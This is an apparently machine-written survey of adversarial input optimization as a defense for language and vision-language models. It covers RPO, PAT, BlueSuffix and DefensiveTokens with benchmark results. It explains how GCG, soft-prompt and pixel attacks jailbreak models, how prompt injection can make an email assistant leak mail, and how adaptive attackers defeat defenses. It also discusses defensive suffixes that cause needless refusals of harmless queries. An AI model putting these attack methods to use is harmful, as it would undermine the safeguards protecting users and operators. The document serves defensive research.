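# Adversarial input optimization as a defense for language and vision-language models

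## How optimized inputs work and how a defender can use them

Adversarial input optimization steers a neural network without changing its weights. A program adjusts the input, step by step, until the output comes close to a chosen target. The technique comes from image recognition, where researchers found in the early 2010s that small, calculated changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Since 2023, researchers have applied it widely to large language models and to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but an optimized input can make them comply. An operator can also use the same search to find an input that makes safe behavior more likely, then add it to every query. Such a *defensive input* may be a text suffix, a set of vectors or an image pattern.

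Attacks on these models come in two kinds. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, the user is honest, and a third party hides an instruction in data the model reads, such as a web page. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, gave the example of a planted message that could make an email assistant send the user's private mail to the attacker. As *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also notes, jailbreaks mostly produce content that is harmful to the public, while injections hurt a particular user. The defender wants the model to refuse a jailbreak, but to ignore an injected instruction and carry on with the user's task.

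### The probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer y to an input x is then a product, with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.25 as the first token, and "cannot" a probability of 0.8 after it, the opening "I cannot" has a probability of 0.2. Optimizers use the negative logarithm of this probability, −log p, as the loss. The loss is zero when the model is certain to give the target answer, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

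The loss depends on both the weights and the input. Ordinary training computes a gradient for the weights, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and uses it to adjust the weights. Extending the same calculation back one more step gives a gradient for the input. Anyone who can compute this gradient can keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, which leaves far fewer numbers to adjust. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) counted 20,480 adjustable numbers in an input of five vectors, compared with 11 billion weights in the model that processed them.

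Carlini and colleagues targeted only the opening of a harmful answer, because a harmful request has many possible answers and checking a long one during the search means generating it token by token. Checking the opening takes a single pass through the model, and they found that a model that begins harmfully tends to continue harmfully.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that the first words of an answer can also lead a model to refuse. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. They then forced the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Forcing safety-trained models to start with a few harmful tokens raised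 the share from near zero to over 50%. They concluded that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of the models' answers.

That is convenient for both attackers and defenders, but the opening is only a proxy for the rest of the response. *DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a vision-language model that starts with "I'm sorry" and then gives the harmful instructions. Safety training can also be made to affect later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a training method that presents examples in stages. It reports that average suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens was 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under a standard method. As safety training affects more of the response, attackers and defenders gain less from the opening alone.

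### Searching through text, vectors and pixels

Text is the hardest of the three to optimize, because tokens are discrete. A gradient may point in a useful direction, but there is usually no token a small step away in that direction. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced, gets around this by using the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. The search starts from a placeholder suffix, 20 tokens long in the original experiments, and repeats four steps:

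1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each position of the suffix. This gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much putting it there would lower the loss.
2. Keep the most promising replacements at each position (256 in the original experiments).
3. Draw a random batch of single replacements from this pool, 512 of them, and run the model on each to get its true loss.
4. Adopt the replacement with the lowest loss and begin again.

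The third step takes the most compute. It is included because the gradient's estimate is often wrong for a change as large as replacing a whole token. Over 500 rounds, this step tests 256,000 suffixes.

GCG can also optimize one suffix for many requests at once by adding up their losses. Zou and colleagues did this with 25 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the resulting suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 requests that were not used in the search. Suffixes optimized separately for single requests had a 56% success rate, but the set-ups differed somewhat, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The 84% result shows that one fixed string can shift a model's behavior on requests it was not optimized for, which a defensive input must also do. GCG was still in use in 2026, when Derya and Sunar's *Revisiting JBShield* applied the same four steps with a different loss to attack a recent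 defense.

Soft prompts avoid the problem of discreteness. A model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. A soft prompt is a set of trainable vectors placed among these embeddings, and it need not match any real word. Lester and colleagues used such vectors to adapt a frozen model to ordinary language tasks. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used them to attack, with this update:

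eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − α · sign(∇L(eₜ))

Here e stands for the vectors, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and α for the step size. Each step changes every number in every vector at once by the same small amount, up or down, whichever lowers the loss. No shortlist or trial batch is needed. Schwinn and colleagues defined two versions of the problem, one that finds a separate set of vectors for each query and one that finds a single set that minimizes the average loss over all queries. An attacker can't type a vector into a chat window, so the attack requires access to the model's weights. An operator always has that access to its own model, which makes soft prompts a more natural tool for defense than for attack.

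Images are nearly as easy. In a typical vision-language model, one network encodes the picture and another converts the result into vectors that the language model reads as if they were tokens. The whole chain is differentiable, so the gradient runs from the probability of an answer back to each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a strong general attack on image classifiers, applies the same signed step and then adds a correction:

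xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The projection Π moves any pixel that has strayed past a set limit back to the limit. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, a pixel that starts at 100 must end between 92 and 108. (Mądry and colleagues write a plus sign, because their attacker raises the loss on the correct label instead of lowering the loss on a chosen target.)

The results of Carlini and colleagues, which predate GCG, show how much easier it is to optimize pixels than tokens. Their best text search made the chat model Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in 8% of attempts, while their PGD search on images succeeded every time, on models that included two built on Vicuna. For a defender, limiting the change to the image has another purpose, since altering the user's picture may make it harder for the model to interpret. Zhang and colleagues left the picture unchanged and used PGD-style steps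 to optimize only a border around it.

### Turning the target around

An attacker picks a compliant opening and searches for an addition a to the query that minimizes

−log p(compliant opening | query, a)

A defender picks a refusal and searches for an addition d that minimizes

−log p(refusal | query, d)

A defender can use the same optimization method as an attacker, with a refusal as the target. Suppose the model gives the chosen refusal to a harmful query with probability 0.2. The loss is then −log 0.2, or 1.61 in natural logarithms. If a defensive suffix raises the probability to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.11. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.41, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers the loss by only 0.11, so a search over many queries gains most from those on which the model is least likely to give that refusal.

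If a defender optimizes an input only to make the model refuse harmful queries, the result can be a useless input that makes the model refuse everything. Defenders have to guard against this, for example by including harmless queries with ordinary answers as their targets, as Zhang and colleagues did. For prompt injection, the target is the correct answer to the user's own task instead of a refusal.

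Researchers reversed the adversarial search on image classifiers before they did so on language models. The standard attack on a classifier looks for the change to an image that maximizes the loss on the correct label. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) minimized that loss instead, which produced a patch that makes an object easier to recognize. On ImageNet images corrupted with noise, blur and similar distortions, a patch covering 5% of the picture raised a classifier's accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although the search had involved no such corruptions. Printed patches also worked on real objects. The classifier recognized a toy racing car in 22% of photographs without its patch and in 83% with it.

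This is encouraging for defenders, but their problem is harder in two ways. Salman and colleagues made one patch per class, so whoever tapes the racing-car patch onto a toy already knows that the toy is a racing car. A chatbot operator does not know in advance which queries are harmful and must attach the same input to all of them. Attackers can also adapt to the defender's input, unlike fog and blur.

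### One input against many

The defender must choose one defense d before any query arrives, and d has to work for every query and every attack on that query. Attackers adapt to the defense. An attacker needs only one attack a that works on one query, can study d before choosing it, and can run the search again if the first attempt fails.

Security researchers usually assume that attackers know the design of the system. Nasr and colleagues apply this assumption to language models and also assume that attackers have a large computing budget. In their view, a defense gives no real security if an attacker can break it in 24 hours with a cluster of graphics processors. Under these assumptions, they broke 12 published defenses, most of them with success rates above 90%.

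The defender has some advantages. It can put its input where users cannot edit it, and it can compute gradients on a model whose weights outsiders may never see. Text searches are also weaker than they appear. Carlini and colleagues built test problems on the small model GPT-2 for which brute force had already found a solution, and the better of two text searches solved only 11% of them. GCG improved on those searches, yet Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks on text unreliable in 2025 and recommended other methods. When GCG fails against a defended model, the model may be safe or the search may have missed an attack that works. A defender who uses GCG to find a suffix may likewise miss a much better one.

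### An objective with two levels

If attackers will respond to the defense, the defender can put their response into the optimization. The form comes from adversarial training, in which a developer updates a model's weights on attacks generated against that same model. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

minimize over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change δ, within an allowed set S, that most increases the loss on the correct label y. In the outer problem, the developer looks for weights θ that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, the developer alternates between the two by attacking the current model, training on the attacked examples, and then attacking again.

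Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, kept this structure but put a text suffix in the place of the weights, partly because attack prompts cost so much to generate that ordinary adversarial training was hard to afford. With the defensive input d written out, their objective is

minimize over d: −log p(refusal | x̂, d)

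where x̂ is the version of the harmful query x, among all the jailbroken versions the attacker could write, that minimizes −log p(compliance | x̂, d)

In Mądry's version, both levels share one loss, so the attack that the inner search finds is by definition the worst one for the developer. Here the levels use different losses, so the attack that the inner search finds may not be the one with the highest refusal loss. For example, one jailbreak might leave the model with a 0.30 probability of complying and 0.60 of refusing, while another leaves it with 0.25 and 0.10, the remainder in each case going to other openings such as a request for clarification. The inner search selects the first because it makes compliance more likely, so the defender never trains on the second, even though its refusal loss is far higher.

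More importantly, the inner problem is harder to solve for text than for images. For images, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several sample pictures and found that the runs on a given picture ended at very similar losses, which suggests that gradient methods nearly solve the problem. Even so, their trained network for CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, classified only 46% of the images correctly under the strongest attack. For text, the attacker may write anything that fits into the model's input. No search comes close to covering all those possibilities, so in practice the worst case in the formula is the worst of the attacks that the defender thought to include.

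### Counting successes

Most studies report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce the behavior the attacker wants. Some instead report a *resist success rate* (RSR), the share of malicious queries that the model resists. A safer model has a lower ASR and a higher RSR. With one attempt per query and the same judge, the two rates add up to 100%.

Results depend a good deal on how answers are judged. Early studies often searched the answer for stock refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if none of 29 strings, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal", appears in the answer. Under this rule, gibberish counts as a successful attack and an apology followed by harmful instructions counts as a safe answer. The rule is especially unsuitable for defensive inputs, because an input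 optimized to make the model say "I'm sorry" will do well on a test that looks for that phrase, whatever the model says next. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues used another language model as the judge.

An attack success rate also depends on how successes are counted. Zou and colleagues reported that a single suffix succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, and that the rate rose to 86.6% when they tried several suffixes and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons use rates that measure different things, so a lower rate in one study need not mean a safer model. Most experiments with defensive inputs were run between 2023 and 2025 on open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for other models.

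A good score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show whether a defensive input withstands attackers who know about it and optimize against it, whether it transfers to models other than the one it was optimized on, or whether it adds weaknesses of its own, such as refusals that an outsider can trigger at will. Operators who rent a model through an interface depend on transfer because they have no access to the model's gradients. Results from attacks suggest that transfer is uneven. The better of two suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimized on Vicuna models succeeded on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5 and on none to Claude 2.

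## A text suffix that triggers refusal: Robust Prompt Optimization

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) is the algorithm that Zhou and colleagues built to solve their two-level objective. It produces a 20-token string with no clear meaning, which the operator adds after every user message in a part of the prompt that users cannot edit. The only overhead at run time is processing these 20 extra tokens per query. Because the string is ordinary text, operators can also use it with a model whose weights they cannot access, and most of RPO's best-known results come from doing so.

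### The algorithm

The search needs a source model whose gradients are available. Zhou and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat, along with 25 harmful instructions picked at random from a collection called AdvBench. They also supplied three kinds of jailbreak: GCG suffixes, a popular handcrafted role-play template, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. The program then alternates between attack and defense:

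1. Append the current defensive suffix to each instruction and attack the result with every jailbreak. The GCG and PAIR attacks are new ones, made against the current suffix, while the handcrafted template stays fixed.
2. For each instruction, keep the attack that makes a compliant answer most probable.
3. Run one round of GCG on the defensive suffix, testing 64 replacements and adopting the one that makes refusals most probable across the 25 attacked instructions.

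Step 3 runs 500 times. Generating attacks takes a lot of compute, so the program returns to steps 1 and 2 only once every 50 rounds, or ten times. Between these updates, the search improves the suffix against attacks made for an older version of it.

Zhou and colleagues regard the selection in step 2 as their main technical contribution. If a suffix stops GCG but not PAIR, it is optimized against PAIR attacks at the next update, so the search cannot succeed by overfitting to one kind of jailbreak.

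The RPO paper reports that optimizing a suffix takes a few hours on one graphics processor and about an eighth as much computation as optimizing a GCG attack. It attributes the difference to the model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests, which makes the defender's task easier. But the settings alone would produce the same ratio, since RPO tests 64 candidates per round and the paper's GCG attack tests 512, both over 500 rounds. The ratio of candidates also leaves out the computation needed to generate attacks for RPO to train on, and each RPO candidate has to work on 25 instructions while each of the paper's GCG suffixes targets one. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the model's tendency to refuse.

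### Results in 2024

In 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke RPO with stronger attacks, so the original results mainly show how well the suffix worked against the attacks of its time. The main test used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests with ready-made attack prompts, and the Llama Guard classifier judged the answers. The table gives attack success rates without and with the suffix.

| Model | PAIR | GCG | Handcrafted template |
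|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (source model) | 4% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2% → 1% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 58% → 0% | 79% → 70% |
| Qwen | 68% → 4% | 11% → 0% | 58% → 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 34% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 1% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The two headline results were attack success rates of 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama-2. The drop on GPT-4 is large, but the result on Llama-2-7B means much less because only six of the 300 attacks had worked on that model without the suffix. Nearly all of the improvement on this benchmark is on models that the search for the suffix never used.

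Some simpler defenses came close to RPO. Adding a few examples of refused requests to the prompt cut PAIR's success rate to 10% on GPT-4 and 8% on GPT-3.5. A perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds very improbable, held GCG's success rate to 1% or less on every model. RPO had a clearer lead against PAIR on Vicuna-13B and Qwen, where the next best defense let through 25% and 13% of attacks, respectively.

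The handcrafted template still worked on Vicuna-13B 70% of the time, even though it was one of the three jailbreaks in the search. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna, an older model with little safety training, responds less to the suffix. The suffix may also have had little training against this template, because the template never succeeded on Llama-2-7B and step 2 probably rarely selected it. A defender who optimizes on a well-protected model may therefore miss the attacks that matter most for a poorly protected one.

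Results were much weaker on HarmBench, a larger benchmark with 400 harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues tested six of its attacks, four of which were not used in the search. The average attack success rate fell from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna-13B, from 27.2% to 18.5% on GPT-3.5, and only from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4. Almost two-thirds of the improvement on GPT-4 came from GCG. The source model, Llama-2-7B, had more room to improve here than on JailbreakBench, and its average fell from 9.7% to 3.2%.

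Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar kinds of request, such as those involving copyright. But PAIR was a familiar attack, and its success rate on GPT-4 still fell much less on one benchmark (from 33.8% to 31.2%) than on the other (from 50% to 6%). The two benchmarks used different requests, attack prompts and judges, and the results don't show which of these caused the gap. Whatever the cause, the 6% figure is a poor measure of how well the suffix protected GPT-4 in general.

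All of these attacks were prepared without knowledge of the suffix. Zhou and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, in which PAIR and GCG could optimize against the finished suffix. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR's success rate rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%, while both stayed at 0% on Llama-2-7B. These results are limited evidence for the defense because the attacks were weak to begin with. Without any defense, the GCG attack in this test succeeded on only 2% of requests to Llama-2-7B, whereas HarmBench's GCG attacks succeeded on 31.9%. They did not run adaptive attacks on the GPT models.

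The suffix also made models slightly worse at ordinary tasks. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, Vicuna-13B fell from 6.57 to 5.96, GPT-3.5 from 8.32 to 7.81, Llama-2-7B from 6.18 to 6.05 and GPT-4 from 9.32 to 9.20. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by two percentage points at most. Models sometimes commented on the suffix. Asked why cats rub against people's legs, one model answered but also remarked that the end of the message seemed to contain a typo. This happened mainly with short queries, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the suffix only to longer ones, arguing that strong attacks tend to be long. An attacker who knew the length cutoff could try to stay below it.

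### What the guarantees assume

Zhou and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that optimizing RPO's objective is "guaranteed to improve robustness, even on unseen instructions and attacks". In their theory, each answer has a reward between 0 (harmful) and 1 (safe), and a prompt's score is its reward under the attacker's best attack. The gain from a defense is the score with the defense minus the score without it.

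According to the paper's opening proposition, the gain is never negative on the prompts and attacks used in the search. This is true if the optimizer finds the best possible defense and has the option of doing nothing, since the best option cannot be worse than doing nothing. RPO meets neither condition, because it tests 32,000 candidates out of an astronomical number of 20-token strings and always adds 20 tokens. The formula also takes the maximum separately for each prompt, which allows each prompt its own ideal defense, but RPO has to use one suffix for all of them.

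A lemma then extends the result to new prompts of the same kind. The gain on these may be smaller than the gain on the original n prompts by up to √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 25 instructions and δ at 5%, this margin is 24 percentage points, larger than most of the improvements on HarmBench. The lemma also does not cover a suffix chosen because it did well on those same 25 instructions, since its performance on them is a poor guide to its performance on new prompts.

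The most ambitious claim is Theorem 3.4, which covers new prompts and a new attacker together:

gain against the new attacker ≥ gain in the search − √(ln(1/δ)/2n) + n·p

Here p is the probability that the new attacker is stronger than the one in the search. The last term has a plus sign, so the guaranteed gain increases with p. Yet Zhou and colleagues read the theorem as a warning that RPO may become less effective when p is high.

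The error comes from the definition of the gain, which subtracts the undefended model's score against the new attacker from the defended model's score against the old one. Suppose the old attacker leaves the undefended model with a score of 0.5 and the defended model with 0.9, a gain of 0.4. A stronger attacker lowers the undefended score to 0.2, so the gain under this definition rises to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the stronger attacker also lowers the defended score to 0.3, the real gain is only 0.1.

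The size of the term is also wrong. With 25 instructions and p = 0.5, n·p is 12.5, but no gain can exceed 1. Fixing the definition would require subtracting a penalty for attackers who are stronger against the *defended* model, which the theorem doesn't measure. The case for RPO therefore depends on the experiments.

### Adding harmless queries to the search

RPO's search uses only harmful instructions. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, developed a similar method at about the same time that also includes harmless ones. Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) produces a 15-token prefix, which goes before the user's message. The program alternates between improving a 20-token attack suffix and improving the defensive prefix d, which it chooses to minimize

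α · [−log p(ordinary answer | harmless query, d)] + (1 − α) · [−log p(refusal | attacked harmful query, d)]

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the harmless queries, which came from a pool of 100 ordinary questions that people had typed into Bing. A smaller α or a longer prefix made the defense stronger and the model less useful.

PAT trains against only one kind of attack, a GCG suffix, and Zhou and colleagues thought this might limit how well it carries over to others. In tests by Mo and colleagues, it did carry over. Averaged over five attacks, the success rate fell from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. For three of the attacks, Mo and colleagues judged answers by searching for stock refusal phrases, a method that favors defensive inputs. They used GPT-4 to judge the other two, PAIR and a related attack called TAP. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR's success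 rate fell from 79% to 1% and TAP's from 55% to 2%, so the result doesn't depend on the phrase list. However, these attacks counted as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer a perfect 10 for harmfulness, which is a high bar.

A handwritten reminder to put safety first did nearly as well as PAT on Llama-2-7B, with an average of 1.4%, but had no effect on Vicuna-7B. Optimization seems to have helped most where the model's own safety training was weak.

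The harmless queries appear to have helped on the models used in the search, where PAT slightly raised MT-Bench scores, from 6.55 to 6.68 on Vicuna-7B and from 6.75 to 6.78 on Llama-2-7B. Scores fell on other models. With a prefix that Mo and colleagues optimized on two Vicuna models, GPT-4's score dropped from 9.32 to 8.77. RPO, which used no harmless queries in its search, lowered GPT-4's score by only 0.12 points from the same starting score. On GPT-3.5, PAT lowered the score by 0.33 points and RPO by 0.51. Neither group tested the other's defense, so small differences like these could come from the set-up.

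PAT did worse against attackers who knew about it. When attackers had access to the model's weights and the defense, GCG succeeded on 23% of requests to Vicuna-7B, up from 1%, and another attack, AutoDAN, on 37%, up from 5%. On Llama-2-7B, adaptive attacks succeeded 9% to 15% of the time. These rates are far higher than those in RPO's adaptive tests, but they don't show that PAT is the weaker defense, because Mo and colleagues tested with a much stronger attack. Their GCG attack succeeded on 36% of requests to Llama-2-7B with no defense. They consider full protection against attackers who know the defense an ideal rather than a practical goal, and aim to stop those who cannot see it.

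### Writing a suffix for each query

A fixed suffix has to suit every query. *BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a defense for vision-language models, instead trains a small language model, GPT-2, to write a new suffix for each query. A larger language model also rewrites the user's text without changing its meaning, and an image model adds noise to the picture and then removes the noise to destroy any adversarial pattern.

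The generator learns by trial and error. It writes a suffix, the protected model answers, and a judge gives a reward R of 1 for a harmless answer or 0 for a harmful one. Training adjusts the generator π to maximize

average of [R − β · KL(π ‖ original GPT-2)]

where KL measures how far the generator has drifted from the original GPT-2, and β sets the price of drifting. This keeps the suffixes close to normal text, so they read like hints or reminders instead of random tokens. It also means that the operator needs only the protected model's answers and not its gradients.

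Zhao and colleagues trained the suffix generator on LLaVA-v1.5-7B's answers to jailbreaks that combine an altered image with rewritten text. On that model, the full system cut the attack's success rate from 61.0% to 4.7%. The generator alone cut it to 22.6%, about the same as rewriting the text alone. Rewriting the text and cleaning the image together cut it to 18.2%, and adding the generator removed another 13.5 percentage points. The 4.7% can't be compared directly with RPO's results because it measures the whole system rather than the suffix alone. The system also takes more computation to run, since every query needs a rewrite, an image cleaning and a generated suffix.

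The training data contained only jailbreaks, so the reward did not discourage blanket refusal. The KL term did not either, because a natural sentence can still make a model refuse. Even so, the share of 500 harmless prompts that LLaVA answered properly fell only modestly, from 81.6% to 78.0%. Zhao and colleagues found that training the generator without the other two parts harmed ordinary answers more.

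In an adaptive test on LLaVA, the attacker ran the same jailbreak method again on the cleaned text and images. The success rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%. However, the system cleaned the new attacks again before passing them to the model, and the attacker did not optimize through the cleaning steps. An attacker that did might succeed more often.

### Needless refusals

Researchers still disagree about whether RPO makes a model refuse harmless queries. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) object that RPO's objective has no term that penalizes refusing borderline harmless queries, which resemble harmful ones. The objective does lack such a term, so the loss would not change if an RPO suffix made a model refuse every question about, say, household chemicals.

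Zhou and colleagues anticipated the problem and reported that RPO does not cause unnecessary refusals. They suggest that the suffix only strengthens the model's existing tendency to refuse, so it has nothing to strengthen when the model sees a query as harmless. That is plausible for questions about cats, but less reassuring for borderline queries, which the model already leans somewhat toward refusing. Their evidence is the MT-Bench and MMLU scores and an inspection of answers. They give no refusal rate, and neither benchmark is designed to test borderline queries.

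Dherin and colleagues did not test RPO either, but their experiments show what can happen when harmless queries count for little. They optimize a safety instruction by its effect inside the model. For each query, they compare the model's internal activations at the last token with the instruction (A₁) and without it (A₀):

λ = (A₁ · A₀) / ‖A₀‖²

A value of 1 means, in practice, that the instruction has almost no effect, and higher values mean a stronger effect. The search then minimizes

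average over harmful queries of [−λ²] + ρ · average over harmless queries of [(1 − λ²)²]

so that the instruction has a strong effect on harmful queries and as little as possible on harmless ones. Setting ρ to zero removes the harmless queries from the loss, which makes the objective one-sided like RPO's, although it still measures something different.

With the handwritten instruction that the search started from, Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, complied with 13.8% of harmful requests and refused 19.6% of harmless ones. When ρ was 5 or less, the search reduced compliance with harmful requests to below 2% but raised refusals of harmless ones to above 50%. With an older method that tunes vectors instead of text, the model refused 61.5% of harmless requests when the method's term for harmless requests was switched off.

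This supports the objection, but the results for text suffixes are less clear. One readable suffix from a search with ρ at zero had a needless refusal rate of 17.3% on Gemma 3 1B, slightly below the starting point. On the larger Gemma 3 4B, a GCG-style suffix from another such search lowered the rate from 26.1% to 23.4%. Dherin and colleagues had picked these suffixes from many candidates by checking them on a separate set of harmful and harmless queries, so harmless queries influenced the choice of suffix even though they were missing from the loss. An RPO user could likewise save several suffixes during the search and discard those that cause too many refusals.

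On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, the handwritten instruction alone led Gemma 3 1B to refuse 44.1% of the harmless questions. Zhou and colleagues did not report a test of this kind, so their results don't show how often RPO would cause such refusals.

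## Learned token vectors that resist prompt injection: DefensiveTokens

RPO can only build its suffix from the model's existing tokens. A soft prompt does not have this limit, and *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one against prompt injection. The paper proposes that a model's provider train five vectors, called DefensiveTokens, and release them with the model. Application developers would then put the vectors before the input when it includes outside text, such as web pages or emails.

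DefensiveTokens were designed as a defense that developers can switch off. Fine-tuning a model to resist injections changes its weights, so everyone who uses the model gets the defense along with any loss of quality. Warnings written into the prompt are optional but give little protection. DefensiveTokens don't change the weights, so when a developer omits them, the model works exactly as it did before. The provider can also process protected and unprotected queries in the same batch.

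### Training the vectors

Each input consists of the user's instruction and data from outside. Training adjusts the five vectors, written t, to minimize

−log p(y | t, x)

where x is the whole input and y is the answer the model should give. The loss comes from StruQ, an earlier method that uses it to fine-tune the weights.

Chen and colleagues had the undefended model answer about 51,000 examples from a public collection called Cleaned Alpaca, and used its answers as the targets. They then planted a handwritten injection in half of the inputs, but kept all the targets the same. For example, if a user asks for a paragraph with its grammar corrected and someone has hidden a different request in the paragraph, the target is still the answer the model gave without the hidden request.

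The unchanged half keeps the vectors from degrading ordinary answers, much as the harmless queries do in PAT. Using the model's own answers as targets also helps, because answers from another source would shift its writing style.

Five vectors for an 8-billion-parameter model contain about 20,000 numbers. Training them took one hour on four A100 graphics processors, about as much computation as fine-tuning needs, because both require passing the gradient through the whole model. Each model needs its own vectors, since a vector trained for one model's embeddings has no set meaning in another's.

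### Results on handwritten injections

Chen and colleagues tested the vectors on four open models, Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and compared them with handwritten warnings and with two ways of fine-tuning the weights, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ trains the model only to give the right answer. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argued that this is not enough for a language model. It has so many possible answers that the right one can gain probability while the attacker's loses little, whereas an image classifier has only a few wrong labels, which must lose probability when the right one gains it. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the right one relative to the attacker's.

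The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four models. The handwritten defense shown repeats the user's task after the data. The StruQ results are for the version that updates all the model's weights, while SecAlign trained only a small add-on to the weights.

| Test | No defense | Task repeated | DefensiveTokens | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 27.0% | 11.0% | 0.24% | 0.20% | 0.51% |
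| AlpacaFarm | 74.6% | 68.4% | 1.7% | 0% | 0.6% |
| SEP | 79.6% | 64.3% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| CyberSecEval2 | 40.5% | 39.6% | 10.9% | 8.2% | 18.2% |
| InjecAgent | 26.6% | 12.8% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| AlpacaFarm with GCG | 95.2% | 99.8% | 48.8% | 28.8% | 37.4% |

Five vectors did about as well as fine-tuning against handwritten injections. TaskTracker is the most reliable of these tests because it has 31,000 examples, each with its own injection. CyberSecEval2 has only 55, so a single example shifts a model's result by almost two percentage points. On InjecAgent, where the planted text is meant to make the model call a harmful tool, Qwen2.5-7B still followed 15.8% of the injections, while the other three models followed 2.7% or less.

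The vectors had almost no effect on the quality of ordinary answers. In AlpacaEval2, a language model judges whether a model's answers are better than those of GPT-4 Turbo. The four models won 29.7% of comparisons on average with the vectors and 29.8% without them, compared with 28.1% after StruQ and 28.7% after SecAlign.

Fuziwara Filho, de Aguiar and Traina (2026), in *A Cross-Lingual Security Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Small Language Models*, repeated the training on Portuguese medical questions and tested injections in five languages. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the success rate of Portuguese injections fell from 99.6% to 3.5%. English injections, which the training had not included, fell from 99.2% to 1.7%. The vectors therefore seem to respond to something more general than particular words. The protection was much weaker on Phi-4 Mini, where 15% to 26% of injections still worked,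 depending on the language.

### Attacks that know the vectors

In the GCG test, the attacker planted an instruction to print a fixed word and optimized a suffix placed after it. The attacker knew the vectors and accounted for them when computing the gradient. The table's last row gives averages, but results differed widely between models.

| Model | No defense | DefensiveTokens | StruQ | SecAlign |
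|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 46.2% | 64.9% |

Chen and colleagues describe DefensiveTokens as slightly weaker than fine-tuning against such attacks. This understates the gap on the Llama models, where SecAlign stopped nearly every attack and the vectors let through a quarter to a third or more. But the vectors did better than SecAlign on Falcon3-7B. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of defense, and no method kept the attack success rate below 46% on either Falcon3 or Qwen2.5.

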